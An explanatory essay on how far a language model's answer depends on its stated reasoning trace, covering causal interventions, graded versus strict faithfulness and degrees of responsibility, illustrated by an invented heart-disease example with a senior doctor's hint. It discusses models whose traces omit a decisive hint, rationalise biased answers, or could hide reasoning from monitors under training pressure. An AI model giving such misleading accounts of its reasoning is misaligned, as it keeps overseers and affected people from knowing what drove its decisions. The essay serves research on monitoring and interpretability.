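# Degrees of Faithfulness: How Far a Model's Answer Depends on Its Stated Reasoning

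## What a reasoning trace is and what it means for it to be faithful

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Many current models respond to a question by writing out some working before the answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or "trace", and also the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model will typically use Pythagoras' theorem to find the hypotenuse (13 cm), then add the three sides to get 30 cm.

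Those lines may show how the model got to 30, as most readers will assume. But the same triangle may have appeared many times in its training text, so that the answer was available before the model wrote a word. In that case, the steps are correct but don't accurately describe where the answer came from. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer.

Many papers assume that reasoning traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, most of them from the year to mid-2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%).

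People first obtained traces by asking for them, with a phrase such as "let's think step by step". Developers later began to train models, now known as reasoning models, to reason at length before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace written on request is under the same pressure as any other output to look helpful and harmless. The training of a reasoning model, they argue, mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the trace only through its contribution to that answer, so the trace may contain things that a polished reply would leave out. They still regard traces as incomplete representations of the reasoning.

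### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The software then either draws a token according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

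In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Anything the person needs in the next interval has to be on the board. For a language model, the board is the text. Real systems store some intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens.

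The model can therefore use the trace to work out its answer. A single run of the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, but the model can write down a partial result for the next run to use. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer, the standard architecture, has to use the trace as working memory for any sufficiently long chain of serial steps. The length at which this becomes necessary depends on the model, and a yes-or-no verdict on a short description may well need too few steps to require the trace.

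The original problem also stays on the board. When the model comes to write its answer, the network processes the prompt and the trace together. With *x* for the prompt, *c* for the trace, *y* for the answer and *M* for the model, generation has two stages:

- the model draws a trace *c* from *M*(*c* | *x*), the distribution of traces given the prompt;
- it draws an answer *y* from *M*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the distribution of answers given the prompt and that trace.

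The answer probability is the probability that the second distribution gives to a particular answer, such as "yes". It can change a lot while the answer stays the same, so many experiments record both.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can affect the second. For a model that reasons before it answers, the variables are the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer. Arrows run from the prompt to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and directly from the prompt to the answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) treats the trace as a mediator between the question and the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the direct arrow a shortcut and locates unfaithful reasoning there.

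The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an arrow is direct only relative to the variables included in the graph. The arrow from prompt to answer represents everything the network does with the prompt while it computes the answer. A graph that also included the network's internal states would replace that arrow with many others.

Both routes can operate at once, and a reader can't tell them apart from a transcript. If the prompt alone determines the answer and the model writes a trace to suit it, the trace and answer will still agree nearly every time, because the prompt causes both. Jia and colleagues conclude that the trace's causal role "cannot be read off transcripts alone", so someone has to change the trace and observe the answer.

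Such a change is an intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaving the rest of the system alone. A randomised drug trial does this when a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer affect the choice. With a language model, the experimenter replaces the trace, so that it no longer depends on the prompt, and lets the model answer. *Breaking the Chain (2026)* applies the idea to structured working such as checklists. The model writes a checklist, and the experimenters edit it to imply a different correct decision while keeping the prompt the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)* inserts a hint into the trace, and the model continues from there.

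A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". Similarly, an answer depends causally on the trace if a different trace would change the answer or make it more or less likely.

Interventions and counterfactuals are closely related, and writers on language models often conflate them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whether the randomness in sampling is redrawn or held fixed. After an intervention, the model generates text with new random draws. A counterfactual is what one particular run would have produced under a changed condition with the same random draws. The paper makes this precise by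 treating sampling, equivalently, as adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. For an existing text, the method infers random numbers that fit it, keeps them, changes the condition and generates again. If a model always takes the most likely token, sampling involves no randomness, so an intervention and a counterfactual give the same result.

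"Counterfactual" also has a looser use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a related question, such as the same medical question about a patient who differs in one or two features.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They leave the details open, but suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the prediction depended mostly on the defendant's postcode. The judge would then weigh the wrong factor, and the defence would have no reason to contest the use of the postcode.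 A garbled explanation would probably do less damage, since the judge would discount it. This is why they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

They also held that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) later tested readers on traces from two reasoning models solving easy school maths problems. Each question marked one sentence of a trace and asked readers to pick, from four earlier sentences, the only one whose deletion made the model write something different in place of the marked sentence. Eighty people answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

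One of the paper's illustrations shows why the task is so hard. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives that figure, but the sentence whose deletion mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting a phrase like this may change the order in which the model says things more than the substance of its reasoning. The experiment also tested links between sentences, not whether the answer depended on the trace. Still, it is good evidence that readers can find a trace easy to follow and be wrong about what led to what.

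A trace can also be indispensable to the answer yet explain very little. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which a formula produces each number from all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs all the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list doesn't explain how it computed 42, because the formula appears nowhere in it. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took it at face value. Whether real traces contain such private codes is a separate question, and Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use language in their traces much as people do.

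Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It need not report everything the network computes, which no trace could do. They set four conditions. Each step must be relevant, so that negating it would affect the conclusion. The conclusion must depend causally on the reasoning. The trace must be complete, meaning that it discloses all the factors that mattered. The reasoning should also be sound by ordinary standards, but they hold this condition less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg had called for a graded notion of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no one, and researchers have since devised several measures, which cover different parts of this list.

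### A worked example: the senior doctor's note

In an invented example, a model has to say whether a patient has heart disease, yes or no. The prompt, modeled on the questions Mayne and colleagues gave their models, describes a man in his forties with chest pain that is not typical of heart trouble, normal blood pressure and cholesterol, and a flat ST segment on his heart tracing, which might be a warning sign.

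Sometimes the prompt also includes the line "the senior doctor suspects yes". This is a hint, a cue that pushes the model towards a chosen answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a similar hint before multiple-choice questions, telling the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option.

Without the note in the prompt, the model wrote trace A, which goes through the normal readings and treats the chest pain as unremarkable. With the note, the model wrote trace B, which focuses on the flat ST segment and the pain, gives the normal readings little weight, and never mentions the senior doctor. Neither trace includes a verdict, and a clinician might find either reasonable.

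An experimenter can pair either trace with either prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava do with their hints, and record the answer probability each time. They can also blank the trace, so that the model answers without any working. The table gives invented probabilities of "yes" for five such cases.

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No note | Trace A | 0.20 |
| Note | Trace A | 0.40 |
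| No note | Trace B | 0.50 |
| Note | Trace B | 0.90 |
| Note | Blanked | 0.85 |

Ordinary use of the model would produce only the row with no note and trace A and the row with the note and trace B. In both, the model answers from a trace it wrote for the same prompt. The other three rows require an intervention. With the note and trace A, for example, the hint can affect the answer only along the direct arrow, because the model wrote that trace before the note was added. With trace B and no note, the hint can affect the answer only through its effect on the trace's wording.

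For simplicity, the example uses one patient and two traces. A model that samples its tokens will write a somewhat different trace on each run, so in a real experiment a researcher would repeat every row over many traces and patients and average the results.

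## Whether faithfulness is all-or-nothing

In the example of the senior doctor's note, blanking trace B lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.05, and swapping it for trace A lowers it by 0.50. So the answer depends on trace B to some extent, but the trace doesn't mention the note. Calling trace B either faithful or unfaithful requires deciding how much dependence is enough, and whether the omission alone makes it unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree instead, while Barez and colleagues set several conditions and require a trace to meet all of them.

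### The argument for degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg were writing in 2020 about methods for explaining language systems in general, many of which highlighted the input words that a model had supposedly relied on. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation is an approximation of the model's reasoning process.
2. An approximation loses information.
3. There will therefore be inputs on which the explanation and the reasoning differ.
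4. A strict standard counts any such difference as a failure, so every method fails it.
5. Showing that yet another method fails is therefore unproductive. Researchers need a way to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

The third step uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a hole. Likewise, if a model can reason in more ways than there are explanations, at least two of those ways must share an explanation.

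An explanation shared by different cases isn't necessarily wrong, though. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a complicated one, gives an example. A program adds whole numbers, and a simplified version rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 12 + 25, the simplified version gives 30, which matches the true sum of 37 rounded down. For 17 + 25, it gives 30 again, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, so the lost information led to an error. A different simplification tracks only whether each number is odd or even. It discards far more information but is never wrong, because whether the numbers are odd or even is enough to determine whether their sum is. For example, an odd number plus an even number is always odd.

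Losing information therefore makes a mismatch possible but not certain, so the argument has to rest on evidence about actual networks. Jacovi and Goldberg point to many papers that found erratic behaviour in the models of the time, which they attribute to the complicated boundaries between the models' decisions. They add that nobody knows which of a model's decisions correspond to concepts people can read, so researchers can't assume that the errors are harmless. This is a good reason to expect any short, readable account of a large network to be wrong somewhere. That claim is weaker than the one the pigeonhole principle suggests, but it is enough to support their conclusion.

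### Three assumptions that one counterexample can defeat

Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why papers kept concluding that methods were unfaithful. They find that the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which are often unstated. Each assumption is a general claim, so a single counterexample is enough to fail a method, but showing that a method passes would require checking an enormous number of cases.

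Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A faithful method should then give the same explanation for any two models that always agree. One pair of models that agree but receive different explanations is enough to refute a method, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to produce such pairs. But the assumption is doubtful. One program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, but it would be correct to explain them differently.

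The same assumption supports a second test, for explanations that can produce decisions on their own, such as a list of if-then rules. If the rules and the model produce different decisions on even one input, the rules are not strictly faithful. A graded version of this test is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree.

The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. A researcher might change an input slightly, find the same decision with a different explanation, and declare the explanation method unfaithful. Reasoning traces would easily fail this test. A model can write two different traces for the same prompt and give the same answer after both, and it may really have reasoned differently each time.

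The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour each word by its supposed importance, rely on this assumption. To test one, a researcher deletes the highest-scoring words, and the heat map fails if the decision doesn't change. But in "the film was not good", the effect of "good" depends on "not". And if a patient's notes mention a heart attack twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, even though the model relied on the heart attack. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumption and note that it has drawn justified criticism.

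So a faithful explanation may fail a test because the test relies on a bad assumption, which is another reason not to judge faithfulness by a single counterexample.

They suggest two ways to grade faithfulness instead. The first is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies much the same idea to traces. It cites earlier experiments in which the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially by task, and infers that faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model. The second is by input. Even if a method is unreliable overall, someone may be able to say with some confidence that its explanation of a particular decision is faithful, and use it for that decision.

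Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge to the field. Some researchers now give traces numerical scores. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scores the unfaithfulness of the answer step and of the whole trace. Models tended to be less certain of their answers when the answer step had a higher unfaithfulness score, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. The whole-trace score had no clear link with uncertainty about the answer. A single yes-or-no label for each trace would have hidden that difference.

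### Four conditions at once

Barez and colleagues call their four conditions (causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness) "jointly necessary", so a trace that fails any one of them is not a faithful explanation. Their perimeter problem shows that a small change can make a trace fail. Suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model may write the same steps as before but copy 32 into the last one without mentioning the added line. The trace still uses Pythagoras' theorem correctly, but the conclusion no longer comes from it.

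One argument for a demanding standard of faithfulness is that people act on traces. In one example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the trace will look for the wrong fault.

However, the standard is less strict than it first appears, because they allow that a trace can leave out much of the computation and still be informative if its steps are relevant and the conclusion depends on them. Their looser treatment of soundness is hard to reconcile with "jointly necessary", because an accurate report of a fallacy would meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. The most sensible reading is that soundness serves a further purpose, since someone who wants to learn from a model's reasoning, or to defend a decision in court, needs the reasoning to be good as well as accurately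 reported.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish between failures by what a reader can still conclude from the trace:

| Failure | Conditions violated | Example | What the reader can still conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | Relevance, dependence, completeness | The model picks an option because of its position in the list and argues for it on other grounds | Very little: the trace is actively misleading about how the model decided |
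| Silently correcting an error | Relevance, completeness, soundness | The model writes that a hypotenuse is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment | The answer is right, but the written route to it may be wrong |
| Taking a hidden shortcut | Completeness | The model uses a memorised pattern and describes a textbook method | The trace is useful if other tests support it, because it leaves things out but is not false |

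All three kinds of trace are unfaithful by the definition, but they range from nearly worthless to fairly useful in the last column, so even the demanding view has degrees in practice.

An incomplete explanation can be hard to distinguish from a false one. For the hidden shortcut, Barez and colleagues cite a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The network used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, along with features that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. If nothing in the network resembled carrying, that description was false as well as incomplete, and it belongs further up the table.

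They also describe a weaker standard, which they call a causal trace. Each step corresponds to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer, but the trace may omit other influences. They regard this as partial transparency, because the reader knows that the steps shown affected the answer but not whether anything else did.

### Wrong one time in ten

Rudin (2018) makes a sharper objection to partial faithfulness in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticizes fitting a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting the imitation as an explanation. Such an explanation can't be perfect, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person looking at one decision can't tell whether the explanation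 is wrong in that case. Rudin concludes that the person can't trust the explanations or the model, and recommends models simple enough for people to follow directly.

Rudin adds that a high rate of agreement may not indicate faithfulness at all. A model might predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately while citing a factor the model never used. Raising the agreement from 90% to 99% wouldn't make that explanation any more faithful. This is a serious problem for fidelity as a measure of faithfulness, though a better measure might still come in degrees.

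Reasoning traces differ from these imitations because the model reads its own trace when it answers, so the trace can be part of the process it describes. But the problem of the wrong tenth remains. If nine traces in ten disclose what mattered, someone reading a single trace still doesn't know whether it does. How much that matters depends on the reader. A researcher looking for patterns across thousands of traces can tolerate some bad ones, but a defendant needs the trace in their own case to be faithful.

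The objection would be much weaker if someone could identify the bad tenth, as Jacovi and Goldberg's grading by input would do. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors meant for this purpose on 14,996 traces. They treat every trace as either faithful or unfaithful. The detector estimates the probability that a trace is faithful, and a threshold turns that estimate into a verdict, so an estimate of 0.9 means "probably faithful", not "nine-tenths faithful". More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random variation between runs. Their own detector could withhold a verdict in uncertain cases, and it did so for 51% of traces to keep its guarantee on errors. For about half the traces, a reader relying on it would be no better off than the reader Rudin describes.

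### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A network computes many things in parallel, and turning that computation into a single sequence of text requires compression and selection, so every trace leaves something out. They call a trace incomplete if it omits a factor, and unfaithful only if it does not align with the computation behind the decision. They support this distinction with experiments in which traces that never mentioned a hint still carried part of its influence to the answer.

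Trace B is a hard case for this distinction. Its discussion of the ST segment and the chest pain does affect the answer, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.20 to 0.50 even without the note in the prompt. But the model wrote trace B because of the note, and adding the note raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90 in total. From the same numbers, Zaman and Srivastava could call the trace incomplete but faithful as far as it goes, while Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it fails their completeness condition.

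The choice of word matters because a clinician who sees two reasons listed will normally take them to be the main ones, and here that would be a mistake. If the note had moved the probability only from 0.20 to 0.21, leaving it out would mislead nobody. If the trace had included the sentence "this conclusion rests on the test results alone", that sentence would have been plainly false. Whether an omission is forgivable depends on how much the missing factor mattered and on what the rest of the text implies about it.

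Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that a model may reach its answer by several routes at once, only one of which uses the hint, and the trace may describe another. Or the model's only route may use the hint, and the trace may fail to mention the hint. Their method can't tell these cases apart. The second is worse for an auditor, because in the first the stated reasons might have been enough by themselves to produce the answer.

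Philosophers of science have long faced a similar question, because many successful theories contain deliberate falsehoods. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that such idealised models give real understanding of what they misrepresent, and that explanations of AI systems can too, even without perfect fidelity. Barez and colleagues cite this argument with approval and ask only that a trace work as an idealised causal model of the computation.

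Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin directly, using an account of idealisation on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. By contrast, the Dutch health institute once built a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. That simplification put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and was later removed.

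This test adds something the idea of "sufficiently faithful" needs, a rule for which errors to allow as well as how many. It doesn't excuse trace B, because the note made a great deal of difference. Sullivan applied the test to two leading families of explanation methods, neither of them reasoning traces, and found that both often fail it.

### The comparison with human explanations

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, thinks critics hold models to a standard nobody applies to people. An important decision can depend on a huge number of factors. The person who made it may be unaware of some, and writing down the rest could take an enormous number of words. Everyone accepts that human explanations leave things out, so it is unclear why a model's explanation should have to be complete.

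The post also questions whether the answer should be a function of the trace alone, a strict property that many experiments test. Suppose someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, and a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to say the last word, which is your answer. "French" is true, but an experimenter who wanted your answer to follow from the words before it would mark you as unfaithful unless you said "Italian", which you know is false.

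In ordinary use, too, a trace can be accurate without the answer depending on it. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer before writing anything, then produce both an accurate trace and the answer from that same computation. If the trace were in a private code, the answer would depend on it even though the trace wouldn't describe the reasoning correctly.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. The first is that in critical fields others can check a person's account against evidence such as official documents and licences, whereas people often use traces without any such check. This is true, but it mainly supports adding checks. With them, a trace might need to be no more faithful than a doctor's account of a diagnosis.

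The second reason is that training can teach a model to keep its real thoughts apart from what it says, whether or not anyone intends it, and people are not normally trained to do this. This seems the most important of the three reasons, because training pressure could remove exactly what an overseer most needs to see, whereas ordinary forgetfulness leaves out all sorts of things. nostalgebraist largely agrees, and expects unfaithful traces wherever training discourages the model from revealing its reasoning.

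Their third reason is that law and morality prevent us from inspecting people's thoughts at will, but nothing similar protects a network's activations. They conclude that matching the trace to the computation is a feasible technical goal. It may be feasible in principle, but they concede that the best methods for checking traces against activations are resource-intensive and scale poorly.

Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. For example, a shopper may list logical reasons for buying something when subtle cues in the surroundings influenced the choice. If model explanations are like human ones, readers should expect some of them to be wrong as well as incomplete.

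### Degrees with a threshold

Faithfulness could be a matter of degree and still allow a yes-or-no verdict, just as a doctor can read a temperature and say whether a patient has a fever. A measure would give a number, and a threshold would mark the point at which someone accepts the trace for a particular use. Jacovi and Goldberg's "sufficiently faithful" is already a verdict of this kind.

*Causal Abstraction* shows how to do this formally, using the theory behind Barez and colleagues' definition. In the exact version, a simple model either is a correct abstraction of a complicated one or is not. The approximate version requires three choices: how to compare the two models' results, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number. In the adding example, the comparison is the gap between the two results. If all last digits are equally likely,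 the simplified program is wrong by ten for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits and correct for the rest, so the average gap is 4.5 and the largest is 10. With a limit of 5, the simplification is therefore acceptable if the gaps are summarised by their average, but not if they are summarised by the largest.

The paper agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, but accepts that for some inputs safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation. A strict standard is compatible in principle with a graded one, because perfection is the highest threshold on the scale.

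One remaining disagreement is about how to combine the conditions. Suppose a trace scores 0.95 for relevance, 0.95 for dependence and 0.10 for completeness. The average is about 0.67, which might look acceptable. But if a trace has to pass each condition separately, as Barez and colleagues' definition implies, this one fails, and its high dependence score can't make up for what it left out. That seems the right result for a patient whose diagnosis depended on a note the trace didn't mention.

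Researchers also disagree about whether faithfulness should require the answer to depend on the stated reasoning at all. If a model has in effect settled the answer to an easy question before it writes an accurate trace, the trace fails Barez and colleagues' definition but satisfies nostalgebraist's idea of what a trace is for. Choosing a threshold won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides want to measure different things.

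They also differ on how to treat a trace whose faithfulness no one has measured. nostalgebraist advises people to read the trace and "assume good faith", while remembering that it may mislead. Barez and colleagues want separate verification before anyone relies on a trace as an explanation, though they accept using traces for communication and monitoring. A monitor looking for signs of malicious intent can benefit from a trace that reveals only some of the reasoning, but a patient who wants to know why the model said "yes" needs to hear about the senior doctor.

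## What "partly dependent" can mean

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 100 patients and concludes that its traces are "70% faithful". At least five different findings could have led to that conclusion.

| What the 70% measures | What it would mean here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | For 70 of the 100 patients, the answer depends on the trace | Which 70 |
| Strength within one case | Replacing one patient's trace lowers the probability of the answer by 0.70 | Whether other patients' traces matter as much |
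| Share of steps | 7 of the 10 steps in a trace affect the answer | How much each of the seven matters |
| Share of factors disclosed | The trace mentions 7 of the 10 things that influenced the answer | How important the missing three were |
| Confidence | The evaluator sees a 70% chance that the trace is faithful | How far off the trace is if it isn't |

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for criteria that measure the "extent and likelihood" of faithfulness. These are two separate quantities, so a single score can't represent both.

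### The same score from different traces

An average is least informative when the answer depends on some traces more than others. The next table compares three invented models. For each patient, an experimenter replaces the trace and records how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. The answer changes if that probability drops below one half.

| Model | Effect of replacing the trace | Average fall | Answers that change |
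|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | From 1.00 to 0 for 70 patients, no effect for 30 | 0.70 | 70 of 100 |
| Strong throughout | From 0.95 to 0.25 for every patient | 0.70 | 100 of 100 |
| Middling throughout | From 0.95 to 0.55 for every patient | 0.40 | 0 of 100 |

The all-or-nothing model and the strong-throughout model have the same average, but the hospital should treat them differently. Each trace from the all-or-nothing model either decided the answer or had no effect, so finding out which would help a great deal. The traces that had no effect may come from easy cases, where the test results leave no doubt. The strong-throughout model's traces don't need sorting, because they all matter equally. Every trace from the middling model matters too, but a hospital that counted only changed answers would report 0%.

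Counting steps has a different problem because it treats all steps as equal. The model's answer to Barez and colleagues' perimeter problem has six steps, and the first two mostly restate the question. If deleting those two changes nothing, only 67% of the steps count as mattering, even though the other four may describe the calculation perfectly.

Counting disclosed factors can mislead in the opposite direction. Trace B, from the example of the senior doctor's note, mentions the chest pain, the ST segment, the blood pressure and the cholesterol. If all four influenced the answer along with the note, the trace discloses 80% of the factors but omits the note, which turned a probable "no" into a "yes".

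Confidence is the easiest of the five to mistake for something else. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a prisoner shot dead by a firing squad of ten marksmen, in which only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows whose. The marksman with that rifle is fully responsible for the death, and the other nine aren't responsible at all. Chockler and Halpern define blame, roughly, as the responsibility one should expect given what the person knew, so if each marksman is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10. That number measures uncertainty about who fired the fatal shot, not a partial contribution to the death.

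A clinician with one trace from the all-or-nothing model is in a similar position. The 0.70 fairly summarizes what the clinician knows about the trace, but the trace's actual influence is either 1 or 0, and testing it would show which. Testing a trace from the strong-throughout model would only confirm the 0.70.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure for cases where an outcome has more causes than it needs. In a 6–5 election, losing any one of the six winning votes would have changed the result. An 11–0 result doesn't depend on any single vote, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the victory.

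Their solution is to ask how many other things would have to change before the vote became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, the vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1):

- At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.
- At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the vote 6–5, so *k* = 5 and the degree is 1/6.
- At 1001–0, *k* = 500 and the degree is 1/501.

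Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0, including the five losing votes at 6–5.

These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. At 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees prefer a measure that generalises a normalised index of voting power, so its values add up to 1. Since the winning voters are interchangeable, each would get 1/6 at 6–5 and 1/11 at 11–0. A degree of 1/6 could therefore describe a voter in a 6–5 win under the normalised measure or in an 11–0 win under the unnormalised one.

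Some evidence suggests that people judge causes roughly as Chockler and Halpern propose. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated how much each member of a team contributed to a result. In one setting, a team wins a cooking contest if at least one member scores highly. When three members scored highly, people rated each of them lower than a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of the three 1/3 and the lone high scorer 1.

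For a trace, the formula gives 1 if the answer would change without the trace, 1/2 if someone would first have to disable one backup, and 1/3 if they would have to disable two. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure a system's fault tolerance. If three components could each do the job, each has a degree of 1/3, and any two can fail without harm. A low degree therefore means that the outcome was well protected, not that the component did little.

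The formula counts changes without weighting them by likelihood or size of effect. Its result also depends on which alternatives are allowed. Suppose the outcome is that "yes" is more likely than "no". With the senior doctor's note in the prompt, "yes" stays more likely when trace B is blanked, so an experimenter who tried only blanking would think the trace unnecessary. But replacing trace B with trace A makes "no" more likely. The definition requires only that some alternative would have changed the outcome, so trace B has a degree of 1 if trace A is among the alternatives.

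### Why interacting causes have no unique shares

A measure can attribute, say, 60% of an answer to the trace and 40% to the rest of the prompt only if their contributions can be separated. Causes can sometimes be divided this way. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) gives the example of a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three, so Suzy supplied 70% of the water. The division works because a gallon adds the same amount whatever is already in the tank.

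Many causes don't combine so simply. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, removing either one prevents the whole fire, so each seems to account for 100% of it, which makes 200%. If the wood is dry enough for either to start the fire alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each seems to account for 0%. There is no fact in either case about what percentage of the fire came from the lightning. The same problem arises when people ask how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment, if the effect of one depends on the other.

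The note and trace B interact in this way too. Together they raise the probability of "yes" from 0.20 to 0.90, and how much of that rise belongs to the trace depends on which change comes first:

| Order of changes | Rise from the note | Rise from trace B | Trace's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note first, then trace B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 71% |
| Trace B first, then note | 0.40 | 0.30 | 43% |

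Adding the note alone raises the probability by 0.20, and changing the trace alone raises it by 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present. Dividing that remainder equally would give the trace 57% of the total increase, but the equal split is a convention rather than a finding about the model. If the note and trace B together had produced a probability of only 0.70, there would be no remainder, and the trace's share would be 60% whichever change was made first.

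Researchers who calculate the share of an effect that passes through the trace therefore have to choose how to treat the interaction. Depending on that choice, two researchers with the same data could correctly report 43% and 71%.

### The dispute over degrees of causation

Some philosophers think causation doesn't come in degrees at all. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether it does. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, explain this with the novel *Good Omens*, which Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored the book more than Gaiman did, but one of them may well have contributed more to it, for instance by having most of the ideas. Likewise, they think, an event either is or isn't one of the causes of an effect, but some causes can contribute more than others.

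They measure a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough for the effect by itself. They divide the probability of the effect given that cause by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes. In their example, a very drunk driver crashes in a mild rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

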